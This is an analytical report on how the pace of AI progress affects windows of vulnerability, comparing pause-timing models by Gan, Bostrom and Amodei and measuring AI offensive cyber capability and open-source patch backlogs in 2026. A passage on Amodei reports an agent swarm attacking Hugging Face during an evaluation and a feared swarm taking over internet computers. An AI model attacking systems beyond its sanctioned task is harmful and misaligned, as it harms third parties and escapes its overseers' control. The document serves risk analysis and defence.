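
Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and 10% a month inside the window. Crossing the window under constant growth then carries a 76% risk of catastrophe. At today's hazard, that much risk would take more than 1,400 years to accumulate. Standing still is not automatically safe, as *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner could add that stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe, while crossing gives a 24% chance of lasting safety.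 That is a good reason to cross at some point, but not now if people could use even a few of those centuries to lower the peak hazard.

A high peak does not make slower growth inside the window safer, though. At a risk of 10% a month, the slower curve's 27.8 months in the window give a total risk of 94%. If only AI progress brings protection, it is better to stay below the dangerous level or to pass through the window quickly.

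The position of a ceiling therefore matters more than whether one exists. A ceiling below 167 hours prevents the harm, one between 167 and 2,000 hours keeps the window open indefinitely, and one well above 2,000 hours hardly affects it. The earlier forecast gave a 30% chance of a ceiling below 2,000 hours. If that chance is spread evenly over the doublings between 16 and 2,000 hours, there is about a 15% chance that the harm never becomes feasible, and about the same chance that the harm becomes feasible but the protection never does.

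## When slower growth makes the dangerous period shorter or safer

Many protections take time to put in place, however capable AI becomes. Safety researchers have to run experiments, governments have to pass laws and hire inspectors, and companies have to repair or replace vulnerable systems. If this work will be finished by a certain date, slower growth delays the harm until closer to that date, or after it.

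*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry and government. It estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. It also describes "adaptation lag", the danger that when capabilities change quickly, developers may not have time to test new safeguards before the next capability arrives. Governments may also learn of a threat too late, because in 2025 their safety institutes tested models only before public release and could not see what companies were using internally.

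### Protection that arrives on a fixed date

In the worked example, AI makes the harm feasible at a horizon of 167 hours. It gets there in month 13.5 under constant growth and in month 16.1 if each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Suppose protection arrives in month 24, whatever AI can do by then. The window of vulnerability then lasts

24 − 13.5 = 10.5 months under constant growth

24 − 16.1 = 7.9 months under slowing growth

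At a hazard of 1% a month, slower growth lowers the total risk from about 10% to 8%, whereas it raised the risk when protection came only with a 2,000-hour horizon.

If both kinds of protection are possible, the window closes when the earlier one arrives. AI reaches 2,000 hours in month 27.9 under constant growth and in month 43.9 under slowing growth. Let D be the date when the protection that doesn't depend on AI arrives.

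- If D is before month 27.9, both windows close on D. The window under slowing growth is 2.6 months shorter because it opens 2.6 months later.
- If D is between months 27.9 and 43.9, AI closes the window first under constant growth, after 14.3 months. Under slowing growth the window lasts D − 16.1 months. The two are equally long when D is about month 30.5.
- If D is after month 43.9, AI closes both windows, after 14.3 months under constant growth and 27.8 under slowing growth.

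| Date of the other protection | Window under constant growth | Window under slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 10.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Month 30.5 | 14.3 months | 14.3 months |
| Month 36 | 14.3 months | 19.9 months |
| Month 48 | 14.3 months | 27.8 months |

The break-even date is month 30.5, which is the month in which AI would bring protection under constant growth (27.9) plus the number of months by which slower growth delays the harm (2.6). The same rule applies when growth has a ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours delays the harm by only one month, so it shortens the window compared with constant growth only if the other protection arrives before about month 29. Under that curve, though, even later protection helps greatly, because the window would otherwise never close.

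Slower growth can shorten the window by at most 2.6 months but can lengthen it by 13.5 months. A forecaster who thinks the other protection will arrive either before month 28 or after month 44 would have to be at least 84% sure of the earlier date for slower growth to shorten the window on average.

### Where the delay falls

The gain is small because most of the delay from slowing growth comes after the harm is feasible. A pause before that point helps much more. If AI progress stops in month 12 for 12 months and then returns to four-month doublings, AI reaches 167 hours in month 25.5. Protection that is ready in month 24 is in place by then, so there is no window. If protection depends entirely on AI progress, the window still lasts 14.3 months but starts a year later.

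The same pause inside the window would not shorten it in either case. The window would still last 10.5 months if protection is due in month 24. If protection arrives only at 2,000 hours, the pause would lengthen the window from 14.3 months to 26.3.

When people start preparing also matters. Suppose the protection takes 24 months of work and nobody starts until the harm is feasible. Under constant growth, the work would finish in month 37.5, but AI reaches 2,000 hours before then and closes the window after 14.3 months. Under slowing growth, the work finishes first, in month 40.1, and the window lasts the full 24 months. Slower growth then makes the window longer, even though the protection depends only on time, because nobody used the extra months before the harm became feasible.

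### Safety knowledge that builds up

Protection can also improve gradually, as the stock of safety knowledge does in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The table adds such a stock to the worked example. Without research, the hazard is 1% a month. Research begins in month 0 and removes a fixed percentage of the remaining hazard each month. The window closes only at 2,000 hours.

| Hazard removed by each month of research | Total risk, constant growth | Total risk, slowing growth |
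|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 24% |
| 4% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 8.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Slower growth becomes safer than constant growth once research removes more than about 8.7% of the hazard each month, because the extra knowledge then outweighs the extra 13.5 months in the dangerous period. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper by Gan, describes the same trade-off. When growth slows, people have more safety knowledge by the time AI reaches each level, but they spend more months at that level.

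Gan's own scenario uses the 8.3% in the table, which he derived from judgments by the AI Futures Project; nobody has measured it. The group judges that going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It judges that a system of safety rules could lower the chance to about 40%. Gan represents those rules as a 12-month pause at the start, and a productivity of 8.3% a month gives the 40%. He notes that other estimates of the danger are much lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

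### What an extra month is worth

Gan gives a formula for the cumulative hazard that a short pause saves, per month of pause:

v = m · A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of spending a month at the present level. The formula assumes that development resumes after the pause along the same path it would have followed without it. The pause is worth it if v is above zero.

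In the worked example, the hazard is the same every month inside the window. With T months left, the hazard ahead is T times the monthly hazard, so a pause reduces it only if research removes more than 1/T of the hazard each month. That threshold is 7% at the start of a 14.3-month window and 14% halfway through. Before the window opens, waiting adds no hazard, so any useful research makes a pause worthwhile.

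In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start cuts the cumulative hazard of 1.39 by 0.117. Pausing then adds little risk because the first model's hazard is only about 0.2% a month, while three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. By month 15.9, a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

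Under one policy, the company puts all its computing into safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and all the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. That calculation sets the productivity of safety research at 69% of its fitted value. At the fitted value, the chance is 2%. However, customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

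These results depend on safety research working and on its lessons carrying over to stronger models. If it produces nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing stretches the period from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes developers do their research with much older models raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes late in the period, when each month is most dangerous. Slowing growth also adds most of its delay late in the period.

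An early pause, however, lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if the research is useless. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the most dangerous capability levels faster. The reduction in risk would shrink or become an increase if the danger of each advance rose more than proportionally with its speed, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner include in their model.

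### A rival that keeps going

Gan's 12-month limit on delay represents the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* models that rival directly. The rival starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down when the leader does and takes a year to catch up.

If only the leader slows down, some rules lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. A monthly limit on risk and a requirement to use older models for research both do this, because they slow the leader late in the period and let the rival catch up when capability is dangerously high.

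A joint pause avoids that problem only for a time, because a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner as computing grows. After two years, the time it needs falls from 12 months to less than six, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries still have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. That limit rises to 25.5 months if both do verified safety research, and to almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures, which rest on assumed payoffs and a stylised rival, suggest that a pause could last long enough to develop protection that takes a year or two, but not a decade.

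### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Nick Bostrom objects to long delays for a different reason: people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and ends ageing. Under these assumptions, launching it at once raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

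Waiting can still be better if safety improves. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and let safety research reduce that chance at a continuous rate r per year. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (0.07%). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) · ln( p · (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

or no time at all if this is negative. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives the following results.

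| Reduction in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress finishes the job early. The longest waits are in between.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Before AI reaches human-level general ability (AGI), researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once AGI exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

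He also lists ways a pause could backfire. One that comes too early may discredit later ones. A pause may also prolong people's exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have reduced. Chips and algorithms may accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and defers them to a later paper. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of everyone's death in return for a thousand years of life. In his view, nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not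 mention consent.

The best launch date depends heavily on whom the model counts. Suppose a planner cares only whether humanity survives, and a successful launch ends all further danger. If waiting carries a hazard of h a year and safety progress reduces the risk from launching at a rate of r a year, the planner should launch when that risk has fallen to h/(h + r). With an initial risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and the 0.1% annual hazard from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years on Bostrom's view. But with a hazard of 1% a month, as in the worked example, the planner should launch at once. Bostrom's earlier date comes from counting ordinary deaths. A planner who sets them aside has reason to hurry only if the waiting period itself threatens humanity.

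### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow down earlier than Bostrom does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that calls to slow AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show much more about what can go wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for better operations, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

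Amodei worries most about speed. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. He also points to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

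His disagreement with Bostrom is partly about when safety research works best, and Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much that matters. If research is equally productive throughout and its findings stay useful, a 12-month pause is best at the start, where it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2, but beginning at the start instead raises the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points, from 27% to 30%.

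The measures now proposed or being tried would delay automation by much less than a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, rejects a full pause and proposes laws that include speed limits. One would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this limit would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it continued throughout. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

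Lifland also thinks that a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, since the United States' lead is far shorter than that. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good execution and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Amodei and Lifland agree that time is valuable, but they disagree about how much each year of research would reduce the risk. Gan's model also depends on this quantity, which nobody has measured.

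### A slowdown that nobody chose

Amodei's argument is about a slowdown that people choose and use to build protections. AI progress could also slow because investors lose confidence, chips run short or existing methods stop working. The time horizon might follow the same curve in both cases, but people could build very different amounts of protection in the meantime.

When a company chooses to slow down, it can move researchers and computing from capability to safety. In Gan's scenario, doing this during a pause makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. If all the computing goes to customers instead, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate, because the company learns only from watching its existing models. At the start of the period, a month of pause with the shift to safety removes more than four times as much hazard as a month with all the computing going to customers.

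Gan does not model a plateau that nobody chose, but the second kind of pause is probably closer to it. A company with disappointing revenue has reason to put its computing into serving customers and to cut research that brings in no money, including safety research. Governments and software companies may also stop preparing for a danger that seems to have receded. In the worked example, a delay of only 2.6 months in protection due in month 24 would cancel the benefit of slower growth.

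A plateau could also help. Staff struggling to keep up with new models would have time to study the current ones, and laws already in progress would have time to take effect. But if chips kept accumulating while methods did not improve, a single new method could cause the kind of sudden jump in capability that Bostrom fears after a deliberate pause. Nobody would know when to prepare for it, because a plateau has no agreed end date.

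## What computer security shows about the window

In computer security, people can partly measure both sides of the window of vulnerability, because public records often show when researchers reported a flaw and when developers fixed it. Attackers and defenders use the same kind of AI to search software for flaws, so better AI speeds up the search for both. But defenders also have to check each flaw, repair it and install the fix, and much of that work still takes people weeks or months.

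### How fast offensive capability has grown

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures time horizons on hacking tasks much as METR does on software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

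In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. In April two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

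The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results. But AISI's tests have the same problem as METR's at the top of the scale. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can't measure how much further its ability extends.

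AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and finished a second range that no model had solved before.

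By August 2026, four publicly released models had finished the cyber range "The Last Ones", the best in seven of ten attempts, according to a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). However, the range has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that AI can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, which is easier than breaking into a well-defended one.

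Attackers have begun to use such abilities. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's security teams found at least one operation that no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. This gives users less time to install a patch after its release.

### What defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the project had uncovered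 at least 129,000 verified flaws by July.

Large companies that repair their own code have kept up fairly well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, nearly half of them in October and November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. Epoch AI found a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 large software organisations and is almost certain that easier discovery explains part of it.

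Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has fared much worse. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and publishes a running count. The table compares its count of 22 May, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with its count of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
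| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those five and a half months, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count of patches stood at 421 in September, so the pace was roughly 100 a month both before and after that count.

Many, but not all, of the unpatched flaws are recent. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

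The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. But VulnCheck also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, about a third of the 629 in Anthropic's headline count. Responding to an earlier progress report, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

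### The steps that depend on people

Before a flaw stops being a danger, someone has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, and report it. The maintainer then has to write, test and release a patch, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than these later steps.

By November, Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the pace. Judging severity also takes people. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

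Maintainers are the next limit. In May, several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can include only flaws that had already been patched, which at the time were 75 of 530. A company working on its own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly without waiting for volunteers or coordinating with outside maintainers.

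That process has fixed intervals. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. In 90 days, the cyber horizon grows by 55% if it doubles every 4.7 months, and by 29% if it doubles every eight months. Slower growth therefore makes the same waiting period less dangerous, just as it helps any protection that arrives on a fixed date.

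The intervals also depend on flaws staying secret. Hackaday reports that in both October and November 2026, details of a serious flaw leaked before the planned release, so developers had to publish their fixes early. Attackers can also find a flaw first. Help Net Security reports that suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter for more than two months before a fix came out.

Some organisations are trying to shorten the human steps. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished checking them. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up. When attackers began exploiting one OpenSSH flaw in November, the US government gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. Moving faster also carries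 a risk, because patches written by AI can introduce new flaws.

Installation is the least visible step. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if nobody has installed it, and Microsoft's totals also count released fixes, so neither figure measures how long users remain exposed afterwards. Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October alone, and Hackaday points out that the administrators who have to test and install them are in an unenviable position.

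### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a reason to expect that better tools will help attackers at first and defenders in the end. Suppose a piece of software has N flaws. An attacker who puts in effort A finds A of them, and a defender who puts in effort D finds and fixes D of them. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

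S = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

Better AI raises A and D together, because it lets both sides find more flaws for the same money. The table shows the result for software with 100 flaws when both sides are equally good.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As the defender gets closer to finding every flaw, fewer are left for the attacker to exploit. The attacker's advantage peaks when each side finds half the flaws, and disappears when that share doubles and each side finds all of them. Slower growth in AI capability would make that last doubling take longer.

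Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the same pattern appears in other conflicts under four conditions. The defender must be able to block any single line of attack by covering it fully, and must eventually be able to cover them all. Until then, there must be gaps an attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must fail if every line of attack fails. They expect these conditions to be harder to meet in missile defense, because interceptors miss and get in each other's way.

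They also relax the assumption that the two sides search independently. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits, because each repair is more likely to remove a flaw the attacker has also found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, which would make much defensive searching pointless. AI may be making rediscovery more common. The OpenSSH team has seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently.

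### Whether the evidence from 2026 fits

The model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find, and in 2026 many did not. Suppose instead that the defender fixes only a share r of the flaws it finds, and that the attacker can use any flaw that remains unfixed. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker can use

x · (1 − r · x/N)

If r is 1, this is the original model. If r is below one half, the number of flaws an attacker can use keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, so better AI never starts to favour the defender. Maintainers have so far patched 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. At that rate, if both sides found all 100 flaws, the attacker could use 88 of them.

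Mozilla repairs the flaws it finds, so it could reach the part of the curve where better AI makes its software safer. For many volunteer projects, better AI may only be producing a longer list of open flaws. Their position will improve if patches catch up, since the 12% fixed so far could still rise.

Defenders also had a head start because Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview first, whereas the table assumes equal effort by both sides. This may have kept attackers from gaining much early on, and the records of actual attacks are consistent with that. Of roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public register in 2026, the US government listed about 200 as exploited. VulnCheck attributes 442 registered flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

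Those low numbers have other explanations. Most flaws are of little use to an attacker, with or without AI, and the official list contains only attacks that someone noticed. A fix for the vCenter flaw took more than two months to appear, so some attacks that AI made possible in 2026 may not be on the list yet.

Nobody knows N, the total number of flaws, so nobody can say how close defenders are to finding most of them. A clear sign that they are close would be the same AI finding fewer new flaws each time it searches code that developers have already repaired. The rising totals from Glasswing don't show how close they are, because the totals also reflect more partners and more code. Developers also keep adding new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defenders only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

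### A plateau at today's level

If the best AI stopped improving now, attackers' tools would keep improving for a while. Companies such as Anthropic control who can use their strongest models, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

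The lower figure comes from short tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models.

AISI warns that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. A lag of four to seven months would put a matching open model between August and November. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts but reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tests of developing attacks on known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, which the best models achieved about 20 times. The lag therefore depends on whether an attacker needs to succeed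 occasionally or reliably.

This spread would happen with or without a plateau, but a plateau would end the defenders' lead in tools. The table shows how far the best closed models are ahead of open ones in time horizon, assuming the lag in months stays the same.

| Growth of the best models | Lag of four months | Lag of seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
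| Doubling every eight months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Plateau, once open models catch up | Equal | Equal |

In return, a plateau would give defenders a fixed level of AI capability to defend against. While AI keeps improving, a new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. A few versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 more with Mythos Preview. After a plateau, defenders could keep running the same models over the same code until they found little more, and use the time to make repairs.

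However, repairs would take longer than the capability takes to spread. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 open reports in Anthropic's count, even if no new ones arrived. If only 44% of all the reports describe real vulnerabilities, the share at curl, maintainers would still need about 16 months. Attackers could have equally capable open models in four to seven months. The gap would narrow with more maintainers, better automatic patching, or a focus on the few flaws that attackers are likely to use.

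The evidence therefore supports the view that volunteer-run software will be more exposed at first, and that defenders may gain later. The evidence for the early period is much stronger, because AISI has measured the spread and Anthropic has counted the patches. The later gain depends on how quickly users install fixes and how many new flaws developers introduce, which these counts don't cover.

### Planning without counting on a stall

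Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attacks by AI are inevitable and that defenders should prepare for them now. For more than a decade, they write, security has relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, who found it worthwhile to tailor attacks only to valuable targets. AI can try thousands of targets at little extra cost, so its attacks can be profitable even if most fail.

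This argument doesn't depend on AI improving further. If cheap, mediocre attacks are enough, stalled progress would not restore the old shortage of attackers, so defenders would gain little by waiting for a stall. Zhuo and colleagues argue that restricting access doesn't solve the problem either, because open models and leaks put the capability beyond any company's control. They want defenders to build AI that attacks their own systems in closed test networks, and to use what it finds to train purely defensive tools. That would speed up the discovery of flaws again, which would add to the backlog unless repairs also became faster.

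AISI likewise advises organisations to strengthen their basic security now, although it says it can't tell from its measurements how the pace of AI progress will change. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, setting up networks securely and keeping detailed logs all help against many kinds of attack. Anthropic notes that these measures also improve security even when a particular patch doesn't arrive in time.
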